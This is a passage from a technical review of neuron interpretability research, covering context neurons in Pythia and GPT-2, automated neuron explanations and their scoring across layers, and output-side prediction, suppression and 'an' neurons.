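The neuron also has an indirect effect through later parts of the model. Some late neurons recognise and continue common German sequences, but only when the German neuron is active. For 189 three-token sequences, removing the German neuron more than doubled the loss. The researchers chose these sequences for their strong dependence on the neuron, so most German phrases probably depend on it less.

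Quirke and colleagues suspect that this arrangement reduces interference. Neurons that detect German phrases may respond weakly to unrelated text, and requiring the German neuron to be active too would suppress many of these false matches. A context neuron could then make it easier for other neurons to share phrases. The researchers also note that the circuit's phrase detectors don't align with single neurons. The circuit is in the second half of a six-layer model, so phrases can be spread over several neurons beyond the earliest layers.

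### Reasons to give a feature its own neuron

A model should gain more from representing French than from representing a rare phrase. Suppose 1% of all tokens are in French text and one token in 100,000 ends a particular phrase. If representing either one reduces the loss by the same amount wherever it is present, representing French reduces the total loss by 1,000 times as much. Errors from interference would also affect 1,000 times as many predictions.

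Gurnee and colleagues note that, as this argument predicts, the most important features in toy models get their own neurons when the features are continuous and differ greatly in importance. They are less sure that the same holds for important binary features. In Pythia, some contexts have a single dedicated neuron only in the larger models, which fits the idea that less important features have to share neurons until there are enough.

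The German neuron became a good detector of German well before the model relied on it much. Quirke and colleagues tested saved copies of the model from different points in training. By the 13th copy, the neuron separated German from English with an F1 score of 0.9. But at the 20th copy, removing it raised the loss on German text by only 0.4%, and the effect didn't pass 10% until around the 100th.

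Other neurons also detected German. At some point in training, 229 neurons, almost 2% of the model's total, separated the two languages with a score of at least 0.85. Most of them soon lost this ability, and removing them had little effect on the loss at any stage. Neuron 669's importance may explain why it kept the ability, but not why so many German detectors formed.

Context features also occur together with many other features. If one neuron represented both French and legal text, for instance, both features would be present at every token of a French contract, and the neuron's nonlinearity couldn't remove the interference between them.

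But this argument only rules out some pairs of features sharing a neuron. A passage is rarely both French and Go code, so those two features could share a neuron with little simultaneous interference. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that even an important feature probably has rare features that seldom occur with it, and that the model may store them together with it.

The third argument concerns evidence that builds up gradually. A standard way to combine such evidence is naive Bayes, which treats the tokens as independent clues:

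log-odds of a context = prior log-odds + Σᵢ log [P(tokenᵢ | context) / P(tokenᵢ | other text)]

Suppose "colour" is 20 times as common in Commonwealth English as in American English, and "Texas" is a fifth as common. If both varieties are equally likely before reading the text, a text with both words has odds of 20 × 1/5 = 4 to 1 in favour of Commonwealth English. Each further clue moves the odds up or down. A neuron that represents these odds can take many intermediate values. Like other continuous features, the odds would be hard to combine with a second feature in the same neuron.

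### Context neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 Small

Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, found neurons that receive almost exactly this kind of sum in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, much earlier than the middle of the 12-layer model.

An attention head collects a weighted average of information from the current and earlier tokens. Gibson chose six heads in the first layer that spread their attention widely and whose weights depend only weakly on which tokens are present. Their combined contribution to the input of neuron j is approximately

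Σᵢ pᵢ c(j, xᵢ)

where pᵢ depends on how far back token xᵢ is, and c(j, xᵢ) is a fixed amount that this token adds for neuron j. The exact weights also depend on the rest of the text, because a head's weights must add up to one. Gibson estimated this effect from a single calibration text and calculated everything else from the model's weights. On 1,000 other texts, the approximation had a median correlation of 0.95 with the heads' true contribution.

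One neuron, which Gibson numbers 704 in one place and 300 in another, distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. Words such as "favour", "Labour" and "Manchester" raise its input, while "favor", "Texas" and "baseball" lower it. The neuron was inactive on the calibration text, so the method can find neurons for contexts that this text doesn't contain. Other neurons respond to astronomy, religious texts or code.

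These results support the graded-evidence argument, but they don't show that the neurons are monosemantic. The calculation includes only six heads and assumes the current token is "the". A neuron also receives input from other heads and from the current token, so it could respond to a particular name or phrase as well.

The published list is also biased towards neurons that look coherent. DeepSeek-R1, a language model, labelled each neuron using the 50 tokens that most increased the neuron's input, and was told to reject neurons whose lists contained many odd fragments. Some labels are still questionable. The neuron labelled "Crime and Public Events" has "suspect", "Police", "football" and "concert" among its strongest tokens, so it might detect local news or respond to crime and entertainment as separate topics.

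### Specialised neurons in small networks

Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026), in *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, trained small networks on artificial data with a structure somewhat like text in different languages. Each input belongs to one of several clusters, and each cluster has its own rule for the correct output:

y = g_c(x · v_c) + noise

The network has to infer which cluster c an input belongs to, because the cluster is not given and determines both the relevant direction v_c and the function g_c. Similarly, a language model has to predict different words after the same token depending on whether the text is in French or English.

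The networks had one hidden layer of 4,096 neurons. Abedsoltan and colleagues call a neuron specialised if its input weights lie close to the plane containing one cluster's average input and that cluster's relevant direction, with a cosine of at least 0.9 between the weights and the plane. They squared each neuron's activations and measured what share of the total came from its own cluster. This share is close to 1 for a neuron that responds only to its cluster, and 0.04 for one that responds equally to all 25. In the table, a specialised neuron counts as monosemantic if its share is above one half.

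| Activation function | Active neurons | Specialised | Monosemantic, among specialised | Both, among active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 16% | 66% | 10% |
| GELU | 431 | 78% | 46% | 36% |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44% | 96% | 42% |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 58% | 72% | 41% |

The active neurons are those that account for 99.9% of the total importance for the output. ReGLU and SwiGLU are gated designs like those in most current language models.

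With GELU, which Pythia uses, most active neurons specialised, but fewer than half of the specialised ones were monosemantic, even by this lenient standard. A neuron can meet it while getting 45% of its squared activation from other clusters. The network had far more neurons than clusters, so a shortage of neurons doesn't explain the mixing. In a second experiment, with 50 clusters and overlapping relevant directions, 65% of the specialised GELU neurons and more than 99% of the specialised ReLU neurons met the standard. The results therefore depend a lot on the data and the nonlinearity.

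These clusters are mutually exclusive, as word pairs are, so by the packing argument their features should be able to share neurons with little interference. Yet the networks developed many specialised neurons, so exclusivity alone doesn't determine whether features share neurons. In this task, a neuron contributes to a calculation that is useful only within its cluster. The German neuron may be more like this than like a neuron that only detects the presence of a cluster.

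Abedsoltan and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified version with very small initial weights, every neuron aligns with a single cluster early in training, and its random starting direction determines which one. The theorem doesn't imply that the neuron is inactive for other clusters. Because the networks have only one hidden layer, neither the theorem nor the experiments can explain why context neurons would be more common at a particular depth.

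### Why nobody has proved that a context neuron is monosemantic

To prove that a neuron detects only French, researchers would first have to decide what counts as French. The French neuron in Pythia also activates on French names in texts in other languages. Many of the code neurons are inactive inside comments, even though comments are part of the code. Gurnee and colleagues think such exceptions fit the neurons' main role, but the exceptions show that a neuron's feature may not match the label a person would choose.

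Rare features are harder to detect. If the French neuron also activated on a chemical name that occurs once in a million tokens, a sample of 10 million tokens would contain about ten examples, too few to see in a chart of all the neuron's activations. A sample of only parliamentary proceedings might contain none. Gurnee and colleagues recommend looking at the strongest activations in types of text where French is unlikely, so that French examples don't crowd out everything else.

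Ablation can miss rare features too. If removing the neuron raised the loss by 1 at a phrase that occurs once in 10,000 tokens, the average loss would rise by only 0.0001. The neuron could therefore matter for specific phrases in other contexts, even though removing it has little effect on those contexts as a whole. The researchers describe the neurons as apparently monosemantic and stress that this is extremely difficult to prove.

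### Are context neurons mostly in the middle layers?

The Go neuron is in the seventh of 16 layers and the German neuron in the fourth of six, so both are near the middle. But to compare models, Gurnee and colleagues used each feature's best score over all layers. Such a score shows that a good French neuron exists somewhere in the model, but not how many context neurons each layer has or whether the second-best layer did almost as well.

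Part of the pattern also comes from Pythia's design, since its first MLP can't use earlier tokens to tell whether "return" is in Go or Java code. GPT-2 runs attention first, and Gibson selected at least 100 context-sensitive neurons in its first layer, which shows that a model can build context features this early if its design allows it. Gibson didn't look for such neurons in later layers, so this result doesn't refute the claim about middle layers.

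A more serious objection is that the experiments on word pairs and contexts differ in almost every respect:

| | Word pairs | Contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed examples | Mostly early layers | Mostly middle layers |
| Length of passage | 24 tokens | Up to 512 tokens |
| Activations in the probe | Last token only | Average over the passage |
| Contrasting examples | Phrases that share a word with the pair | Other languages or sources |

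Averaging a neuron's activation over many tokens makes weak signals much easier to detect. Suppose the activation is higher in French by only a tenth of a standard deviation. If half the examples are French, the best cutoff at a single token would distinguish French from other text correctly about 52% of the time. Averaging over 512 independent tokens would raise this to about 87%. Tokens in real text aren't independent, so the improvement would be smaller.

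Averaging also hides the kind of mixing that the researchers found in early layers. For example, a neuron might have an activation of 3 on every French token and on "factors" in "prime factors", and zero elsewhere. Its average would be 3 in a French passage but about 0.006 in a 512-token English passage that contains "prime factors" once, so the probe would classify it as an excellent French neuron. The later recordings at every token reduce this problem, but a rare phrase can still go unnoticed among millions of other activations.

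Context neurons also make up a tiny part of any layer. Even if each of the study's 27 contexts had its own neuron in the same layer of the one-billion-parameter model, those neurons would be 0.3% of the layer. The layer's other neurons could still be as polysemantic as those in early layers.

A better test would compare the same feature across layers. Researchers could find the best French neuron and the best "social security" neuron in every layer, then search the same text for unrelated features that activate each one. If French neurons in early layers responded to as few unrelated features as those in the middle, the contrast would come from the type of feature, and depth would matter only because different layers detect different features.

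## Automated explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons, scored layer by layer

Reading a neuron's activating texts by hand is slow, and the annotators in the 2020 key-value experiment covered only 160 neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write a short explanation for every MLP neuron in GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. They scored each explanation by how well it predicted the neuron's activations. The scores fell with depth, so early neurons were the easiest to explain. This seems to conflict with the results from Pythia, where neurons in early layers responded to many unrelated phrases.

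### Explanation, simulation and scoring

Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe the method in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of notes for a university course. Bills and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 text excerpts and took the 20 that activated each neuron most strongly. GPT-4 received excerpts as lists of tokens with their activations, rescaled from 0 to 10, and wrote a short explanation such as "words related to the military".

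A second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, then received the explanation and a set of excerpts, but not the real activations. It estimated the neuron's activation at each token by assigning probabilities to the integers from 0 to 10 and taking their probability-weighted average. If it gave 8 and 10 a probability of one half each, its estimate was 9.

The explanation score is the correlation between the estimated and real activations. It is 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion and around 0 if they are unrelated.

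A simplified case shows how this score relates to polysemanticity. Suppose a neuron is rarely active and always has the same activation when it is, and the simulator predicts only that value or zero. The correlation is then approximately

score ≈ √(precision × recall)

Precision and recall apply to the simulator's predictions of when the neuron is active. If a neuron responds equally often to two unrelated features and the explanation mentions only one, precision is 1, recall is ½ and the score is about 0.71. With 44 such features, the score is about 0.15. But a neuron with a single feature and a poor explanation can also score 0.15, so we can't infer the number of features from the score.

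Bills and colleagues also used a more direct test, which replaces the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones while the model runs:

ablation score = 1 − D(simulated) / D(mean)

D(simulated) is the average change in the model's next-token probabilities after this replacement. D(mean) is the change when the neuron instead has its average activation at every token. The score is 1 if the simulated activations leave the predictions unchanged, and 0 if they do no better than the constant average. This test takes a lot of compute, so the researchers mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute. They also checked that people preferred the higher-scoring explanations, because GPT-4 could have written explanations that helped the simulator but made no sense to a person.

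### Random excerpts and top activations

Random-only scoring tests an explanation on randomly chosen excerpts. Most neurons are rarely active, so a small sample may contain no activations to predict. If one excerpt in 1,000 activates a neuron, five random excerpts have about a 0.5% chance of including an activation.

Top-and-random scoring uses both excerpts that activate the neuron most strongly and excerpts chosen at random. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual set as five of each. The top excerpts ensure that there are some activations to predict, and the random ones lower the scores of explanations that are too broad.

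But top-and-random scoring can miss most of what a polysemantic neuron does. Suppose "social security" produces a neuron's strongest activations but accounts for only 1% of all its activations. An explanation that mentions only this phrase could score almost 1 on the ten excerpts. Over a very large random sample, its recall would be 0.01 and its score about 0.1.

### Scores in GPT-2 XL

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI released explanations and scores for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, or 6,400 per layer. They report that more than 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, though most of the neurons these explanations described were not very interesting. Huang and colleagues put the number at about 1,700, or 0.6% of the total. The vast majority of explanations scored poorly, and the average score was 0.151.

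The scores fell with depth. They also fell sharply when Bills and colleagues explained larger models, which OpenAI suggests may be because later layers are harder to explain.

Much of the decline across GPT-2 XL probably happened in the first ten layers. Neurons in layer 10, about a fifth of the way through the model, had an average score of 0.147, slightly below the average for the whole model. If scores had declined steadily, the layer 10 average would be clearly above the whole-model average. This comparison assumes that the two averages come from the same sample.

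For comparison, Bills and colleagues built a lookup table of each neuron's average activation on each token, and used that average as the prediction regardless of context. They also had GPT-4 write explanations from each table's top entries, and plotted the scores of all three methods by layer.

A lookup table can represent some kinds of polysemanticity that a short explanation can't. If a neuron responds to 50 unrelated tokens, the table has 50 high entries. So if the table predicts a neuron much better than any explanation does, the neuron may be polysemantic. But the table can't represent a neuron that detects word pairs, because it stores only one value for "factors", whether the previous word is "prime" or "risk". Bills and colleagues also looked for neurons that explanations predict better than the table does, in order to find neurons that depend on context, including some that respond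 to similes.

### Directions that are easier to explain than neurons

Because neurons are often polysemantic, Bills and colleagues also searched layer 10 for weighted combinations of neurons, called directions, that were easier to explain. They started with a random direction and had GPT-4 explain and simulate its activations. They then held the simulated activations fixed and adjusted the weights so that the direction's actual activations correlated better with them. Repeating these steps produced directions with an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The average direction scored higher than about 98.5% of neurons.

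This result is consistent with features being spread over several neurons. But the procedure selected directions for their high scores, while the average for neurons includes many with low scores. Some of the gap would therefore appear even if most features had their own neurons.

Layer 10 is in the first quarter of the model. Gurnee and colleagues inferred more superposition in that part of the Pythia models from their weights. The experiment covers only this layer, so it can't show whether the gap shrinks with depth. Repeating it in every layer would help distinguish two causes of low scores. If directions in a late layer scored well but its neurons didn't, the features would probably be spread over several neurons. If the directions also scored poorly, the features might be hard to describe.

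### Why early neurons can score well and still mix features

The best example is neuron 111 in the smallest Pythia model. Sixteen of its 20 strongest activations were on one group of German words, so an explainer would probably describe it as a neuron for those words.

Bills and colleagues didn't study neuron 111, but we can estimate its score. If the description covers 80% of the top activations, recall on those excerpts is 0.8. With perfect precision and no other activations in the random excerpts, the score would be √0.8, or about 0.89. The neuron could therefore be among the best-explained in a model, even though it also responds to many unrelated phrases.

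A high score for an early neuron therefore doesn't contradict the Pythia results. It means that a short description predicts the neuron's activations on a few selected excerpts, whereas the Pythia study searched hundreds of millions of tokens for anything that activated a neuron. Early neurons tend to score higher if their strongest activations depend on one token or a short phrase, because such patterns are easy to describe. The GPT-2 models trained from different random starting weights had many such neurons in their first two layers.

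The early layers of GPT-2 XL could also be less polysemantic than those of Pythia. The models differ in size, training data and design, and nobody has searched for word pairs in GPT-2 XL in the same way. Researchers could check this directly by sampling random neurons from each layer and measuring what share of all their activations the explanations cover. If this share were low in early layers despite their high scores, the same neurons would be both easy to explain and highly polysemantic.

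### An audit of the best-explained neurons

Huang and colleagues ran part of this check on 300 of the neurons that scored at least 0.8. They had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing words that fit each explanation. They also searched a large body of text for other words and phrases that activated each neuron, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether these fit the explanation.

On average, the neurons activated on 64% of the words that fit their explanations (precision). Only 50% of the words and phrases that activated a neuron fit its explanation (recall). The average F1 score was 0.56, compared with zero for explanations paired with random neurons. Even among these 300 neurons, those with higher explanation scores didn't tend to have higher F1 scores.

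One neuron's explanation was "color-related words". The neuron activated on "violet" but not on "magenta", which the model splits into two tokens. It also activated in an unrelated sentence about a woman opening her own bakery.

The low recall matters more for polysemanticity, because it means the best-explained neurons often respond to things their explanations leave out. Some of these may be unrelated features, as with neuron 111. But an explanation can also be too narrow for a monosemantic neuron, and Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, however weak. They also didn't report recall by layer, so the audit doesn't establish whether explanations leave out more in early layers than in late ones.

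A wrong explanation can still get a perfect score. In their example, a neuron activates only on "2000", but its explanation is "year 2000 and 2001". The mistake affects the score only if one of the random excerpts contains "2001". If one excerpt in 10,000 does, the chance that a sample of five includes such an excerpt is about 0.05%.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affect what the model does. In one task, the model completed sentences such as "The capital of Canada is". They replaced the activations of selected neurons with their values from a sentence about another country, and checked whether the answer changed to that country's capital. Other tasks involved verb tenses, converting units and comparing numbers.

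In most tasks, choosing neurons by their GPT-4 explanations worked no better than choosing them at random, though it worked somewhat better for numbers. Choosing the neurons whose activations best tracked the relevant words worked much better in all the tasks, so the layers did contain useful neurons.

These effects changed with depth. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best tracked a concept accounted for 80% of the effect. In middle and later layers, replacing activations had an effect only when the researchers replaced them in several consecutive layers at once. Later layers may spread information more widely or carry several copies of it, and neither requires their neurons to be more polysemantic. Huang and colleagues found no task where changing a single neuron was enough.

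### What makes late neurons hard to explain

Low scores in late layers could come from neurons mixing features, but some evidence suggests that late features are also harder to describe. Singh and colleagues used *SASC*, another automated method that Atkinson and Feucht describe, to have GPT-3 explain features of BERT rather than neurons. The scores again fell in later layers. A technique similar to a sparse autoencoder had already separated the features, so mixing is a less likely cause of the decline.

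In *Neuron to Graph*, Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) replaced written explanations with graphs of token patterns. For each neuron in a six-layer SoLU model, they took ten of the examples that activated it most strongly, removed unnecessary context, tried substitutes for the important tokens, and combined the results into a graph. They then used the graph to predict strong activations in ten other examples. According to the survey *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), precision and recall were high in early layers and gradually fell in later ones.

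A graph, unlike a short explanation, can store unrelated phrases as separate branches, so it can represent two unrelated phrases as easily as two similar ones. But a neuron that responds to dozens of phrases could still score badly, because most of them wouldn't be among the ten examples used to build the graph. The method also works poorly for neurons that depend on a topic or a long passage. The decline in scores therefore doesn't show whether responding to many phrases or depending on broader context matters more.

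Late neurons do depend on longer passages, at least in a newer model. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, picked 128 random neurons from each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found the 20 passages that activated each neuron most strongly. They used gradients to estimate how much each earlier token contributed to the activation. The eight preceding tokens accounted for the activations well only in the first three layers and became increasingly insufficient in later ones. A neuron could respond to a single feature that depends on a whole paragraph, and an explainer could easily miss it.

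The method also describes only what activates a neuron. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops, which might signal that the next word needs a capital letter or might count sentences. The explanation would be the same in either case. This is a particular problem for neurons in late layers whose role is to affect the next token, because the texts that activate them may have little in common except what comes next.

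### A different curve in Llama

The research organisation Transluce later repeated the exercise on a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) described all 458,752 of its MLP neurons, which are spread over 32 layers of 14,336. The average score fell from layer 1 to layer 11, about a third of the way through the model, and then rose. The later layers didn't show the decline seen in GPT-2 XL.

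Choi and colleagues used a different method. They sampled 25 descriptions per neuron and kept the one that scored best. They trained a small simulator instead of prompting a large model, and tested each description on 20 top excerpts and five random ones. Llama's gated neurons can have strongly negative as well as positive activations, so each neuron got a separate description and score for each sign.

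Sampling several descriptions of a neuron can greatly raise its best score. For one neuron in the last layer, five sampled descriptions scored 0.86, 0.28, 0.08, 0.04 and 0.01. The best one listed word fragments such as "ab", "LAB" and "CAB", while the one that scored 0.08 was about stability and reliability. With a single attempt, this neuron would probably have looked impossible to explain. If late neurons often need several attempts, the decline in GPT-2 XL's scores may partly reflect the explainer's limits.

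Scoring a neuron's positive and negative activations separately can hide polysemanticity, because a neuron could get two high scores even if the two signs correspond to unrelated features. One Llama neuron has strong positive activations on phrases such as "east coast" and strong negative ones on places in the Pacific Northwest, though these are at least related.

In layers 14 to 18 and in the last two layers, the scores formed two separate peaks. Some neurons there were much easier to describe than others, so a layer's average score may not represent a typical neuron. The easier group in the middle layers could include context neurons like those in Pythia, but the scores don't show what kinds of features the two groups detect.

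The same curve appeared with three different explainers, so it's unlikely to depend on just one of them. But Choi and colleagues used the same trained simulator each time. On a sample of 100 neurons, changing the simulator affected scores far more than changing who wrote the descriptions. Automated descriptions averaged 0.61 with the trained simulator and 0.38 with an ordinary language model prompted to do the same job. Descriptions by a human expert scored 0.55 and 0.34 respectively.

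For this reason, Llama's higher scores don't show that its neurons are less polysemantic than those of GPT-2 XL. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) similarly finds that choices in the explanation and scoring process account for most of the variation in scores for sparse autoencoder features. Comparing layers within one study is safer, but a simulator could still be better at predicting responses to token patterns than to long-range context. Scoring both models with the same process would show whether their layer curves really differ.

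Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their scores mostly reflect the strongest activations. They found neurons whose descriptions were about the Bible but which also activated on unrelated text, and suggest that superposition may be the cause.

### Several descriptions per neuron

A single description leaves out any other features a neuron has. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) introduces a method that writes five descriptions per neuron. PRISM takes 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of a neuron's average activations, groups them into five clusters by meaning, and has a language model describe each cluster.

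To test a description, the researchers generated ten texts that matched it and compared the neuron's activations on these with its activations on 1,000 ordinary texts. The result, called AUC, is the probability that the neuron is more active on a matching text than on an ordinary one, so chance is 0.5. They used 20 random neurons from each of layers 0, 20 and 40 of GPT-2 XL:

| Descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons | AUC |
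|---|---|
| Best of PRISM's five | 0.85 |
| Average of PRISM's five | 0.65 |
| Single explanation by Bills and colleagues | 0.64 |
| Best of five random descriptions from other neurons | 0.65 |
| Average of five random descriptions from other neurons | 0.52 |

The explanations by Bills and colleagues did about as well as PRISM's average description. The best of PRISM's five descriptions did much better, but part of that improvement comes from having more attempts, since taking the best of five also raised the result for random descriptions from 0.52 to 0.65.

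PRISM measures a neuron's polysemanticity by how much its five descriptions differ in meaning. The researchers found no consistent trend in this measure with depth in the four models they examined, two of which they studied through sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons. With only 20 neurons per layer, they could have missed a moderate trend. The best descriptions were most accurate in the middle layer in most of the models, but in the late layer in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

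For Llama, the five descriptions of a neuron were often almost as different from one another as descriptions of five separate neurons. This could reflect extreme polysemanticity, or many of the descriptions may have been wrong, since their average AUC was only 0.52. PRISM also ranks excerpts of up to 512 tokens by the neuron's average activation, whereas Choi and colleagues ranked short excerpts by the highest activation at any token. A neuron that responds strongly to one word could therefore have a clear description in their data and five unrelated ones in PRISM's.

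The two approaches also give different results for neuron 3815 in the last layer of GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI listed as possibly monosemantic. PRISM's descriptions of it include quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles. But PRISM always makes five clusters, even for a neuron with one feature, and the excerpts in a cluster can share a topic unrelated to why the neuron is active. To confirm that this neuron is polysemantic, researchers would need to check that each of these features activates it without the others.

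## Neurons that act on the next token in the last layers

A neuron in the last layers that is hard to explain from its activating texts may still have a consistent effect on the next-token prediction. For example, it could activate in passages about fruit, contracts and the weather, and make "an" more likely as the next word each time. Researchers find such neurons by examining their output weights. Judged by these weights, late neurons can look much less polysemantic than their activating texts suggest.

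### Reading a neuron from its output weights

The unembedding matrix, which turns the final residual stream into next-token scores, has one row for every token in the vocabulary. A token's score is the dot product of its row and the stream. A neuron with activation a and value w therefore changes the score of token t by approximately

a × (uₜ · w)

where uₜ is the token's row. Because the model converts scores to probabilities with an exponential function, adding to a score multiplies the token's odds. Suppose the dot product is 0.6 for "an" and zero for "a". An activation of 5 then adds 3 to the score of "an" and multiplies its odds against "a" by e³, or about 20. If the odds were 1 to 10 before, they are now 2 to 1.

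The dot products depend only on the model's weights, so researchers can list every token that a neuron raises or lowers without running any text. This means a small sample can't cause them to miss a rare effect, as it can with a rare activation. A positive activation changes the size of the effects but not the order of the list. In gated models, activations can also be strongly negative, so the same neuron can lower the tokens it usually raises.

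The formula is approximate because the final layer normalisation rescales the stream before the unembedding. It also leaves out how later layers respond to what the neuron adds. This omission matters less in the last few layers, where Ahn and Yu found most of the neurons with a large direct effect.

### Groups of tokens that values promote

The 2020 key-value experiment compared only the top token of each value with the next word in a text. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) looked at the top 30 tokens in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. They picked ten random values from each layer of the same 16-layer Wikipedia model and of a 12-layer GPT-2, 280 in total. Graduate students searched each list for patterns shared by at least four tokens, either semantic, such as mammals, or syntactic, such as past-tense verbs. For the Wikipedia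 model, the students could also label tokens as names, which make up much of its vocabulary.

One value in GPT-2 favours "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi". Another, in the Wikipedia model, favours adverbs such as "largely" and "rapidly". The overall results were:

| | Wikipedia model | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Top tokens that fit a pattern | 55% | 37% |
| The same for random vectors | 23% | 16% |
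| Range across layers | 40–70% | 20–65% |
| Patterns per value | 1.5 | 1.1 |

The 2020 experiment found 3.6 patterns per key in the same Wikipedia model, but this higher count is weak evidence that the model's neurons are more mixed on the input side than on the output side. The students looking at values had to find patterns in isolated tokens, which is harder than finding them in whole passages, and the rule was slightly different. Geva and colleagues think their annotators missed many patterns. The averages also include values with no pattern, and a value whose top tokens seem random could be promoting several groups with fewer than four tokens each on the list.

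The averages of 1.5 and 1.1 cover all layers, so they can't show whether late values promote fewer groups than early ones. Every layer had values with recognisable patterns, but ten values are too few for a precise comparison between layers.

The lists do predict what happens when researchers change the activations. Geva and colleagues chose ten values in GPT-2 that promote words such as "safe" and "thank", and fixed their neurons' activations at 3. On prompts that tend to produce toxic text, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. The model also became somewhat worse at predicting text, and its perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3.

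Geva and colleagues found that in most layers, the neurons with the largest effects tended to raise the score of the leading candidate for the next token. In the last two layers of a 24-layer GPT-2 and the last three of the Wikipedia model, some neurons strongly lowered that score.

### Prediction and suppression neurons by depth

In their 2024 study of GPT-2 models with different random starting weights, Gurnee and colleagues replaced annotators with a statistical test. They compared each neuron's output weights with every token's row in the unembedding, and described the resulting distribution with two numbers:

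skew = average of z³

kurtosis = average of z⁴

Here z is the number of standard deviations between a token's value and the average over all tokens. A bell curve has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. If a neuron raises 250 out of 50,000 tokens by the same amount and leaves the rest unchanged, the skew is about 14 and the kurtosis about 198. If it lowers those 250 tokens instead, the skew is about −14 and the kurtosis stays the same.

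Gurnee and colleagues divide neurons with high kurtosis into prediction neurons, which have positive skew, and suppression neurons, which have negative skew. One prediction neuron raises the scores of numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years. One suppression neuron lowers the scores of tokens that contain an opening parenthesis. They also describe partition neurons, which split the vocabulary in two, for example by raising the scores of tokens that begin with a space and lowering the scores of those that don't.

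In all five GPT-2 medium models, prediction neurons became increasingly common after about the middle layer. Near the final layer, suppression neurons suddenly outnumbered them. Five Pythia models, with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, showed largely the same pattern, which suggests that it isn't just an artifact of GPT-2 using the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them at the end.

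In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark ran the test on 11 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Phi families. The number of prediction neurons peaked about 85% of the way through, and suppression neurons were densest in the final layers. The researchers also applied the unembedding to the residual stream after each layer, to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. This early prediction changed little in the first half of the model, then moved towards the final prediction as prediction neurons became common. The researchers based the last two of their four stages, prediction ensembling and residual sharpening, mainly on these results, but they stress that the boundaries between stages are fuzzy.

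The rise in prediction neurons doesn't show that late neurons have a single purpose, because the test doesn't measure how many groups of tokens a neuron promotes. A neuron that raised the logits of 250 years and 250 words for drinks would have a skew of about 10 and a kurtosis of about 98, so it would still look like a prediction neuron. When Gurnee and colleagues examined skew in the last four layers, they included every neuron with a kurtosis above 10. Their clearest examples affect coherent groups of tokens, but they found these by checking the tokens' properties as well as the shape of the distribution of logit effects.

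The size of the vocabulary is also a reason to expect some mixing on the output side. GPT-2 XL has 76,800 neurons in its last 12 layers and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. If each token had five neurons that raised its score, each neuron would have to raise the scores of more than three tokens on average. Those tokens could be related, like years, in which case the neuron would be faceted rather than polysemantic. The model can also raise a token's score with attention heads, so it doesn't need neurons for every token.

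### Several neurons for one prediction

Late layers seem to use several neurons for the same prediction. Lad and colleagues tested this with the ending "ing", which GPT-2 often has to predict as a separate token. They gave the model 24 tokens of context and trained probes to predict from its neurons whether "ing" came next. The probes used 32 of the most active prediction and suppression neurons, first one at a time and then in groups. Every group did better than any single neuron, and some groups of prediction neurons were more accurate than the model itself.

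"Ing" therefore has a distributed representation, even if each of these neurons affects nothing else. The neurons might all respond to the same thing but make different errors, which would partly cancel when the neurons are combined. A probe has its own trained weights, so its success alone doesn't prove that the model combines the neurons in this way. But the neurons' effects on a token's score add together, apart from the rescaling in the last layer normalisation, so the model has a simple way to combine them.

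Suppression neurons fit this account less obviously. Gurnee and colleagues noticed that a neuron that lowers the scores of years is much more active when the next token is a year. They think such neurons activate when a year is plausible but not certain, and correct for other neurons that have raised the scores of years too far. If so, a prediction neuron and a suppression neuron can respond to similar passages and have opposite effects. In some Pythia models, predictions became less certain in the final layers, which would be consistent with suppression neurons reducing overconfidence.

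### The "an" neuron in GPT-2 Large

The choice between "a" and "an" depends on the sound of the following word, which a language model has not yet written when it chooses. Miller and Neo (2023), in *We found an neuron in GPT-2*, looked for the part of GPT-2 Large that makes this choice. Their prompt described picking a pear from a pear tree, then continued "I climbed up the apple tree and picked". The model gave "an" a probability of 64%.

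They then replaced "apple" with "lemon", so that the model preferred "a". To find out which parts of the model were responsible, they ran it on the lemon prompt while replacing some of its activations with those from the apple prompt. This method is called activation patching. They measured how much of the original difference between the scores of "an" and "a" came back:

recovery = (patched difference − lemon difference) / (apple difference − lemon difference)

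Patching only neuron 892 in layer 31 recovered 50% of the difference. Patching the whole MLP layer recovered 49%, so the layer's other neurons had no net effect. The model has 36 layers, numbered from zero, so the neuron is close to the 85% depth where prediction neurons peak.

The neuron's value has a far higher dot product with "an" than with any other token except a few variants, such as "An", so the neuron has one purpose on the output side. Miller and Neo also ran the model on about 10 million tokens of varied text. The more active the neuron was, the more often "an" was the model's top prediction, and at the highest activations it always was.

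The neuron activates most strongly on tokens that come just before "an". It activates on "picked" in the apple story, and we expect it to activate on "half" in "half an hour" or "such" in "such an event". These passages needn't share a topic, a word or a grammatical structure. An annotator who grouped them by subject would find many unrelated groups and call the neuron polysemantic.

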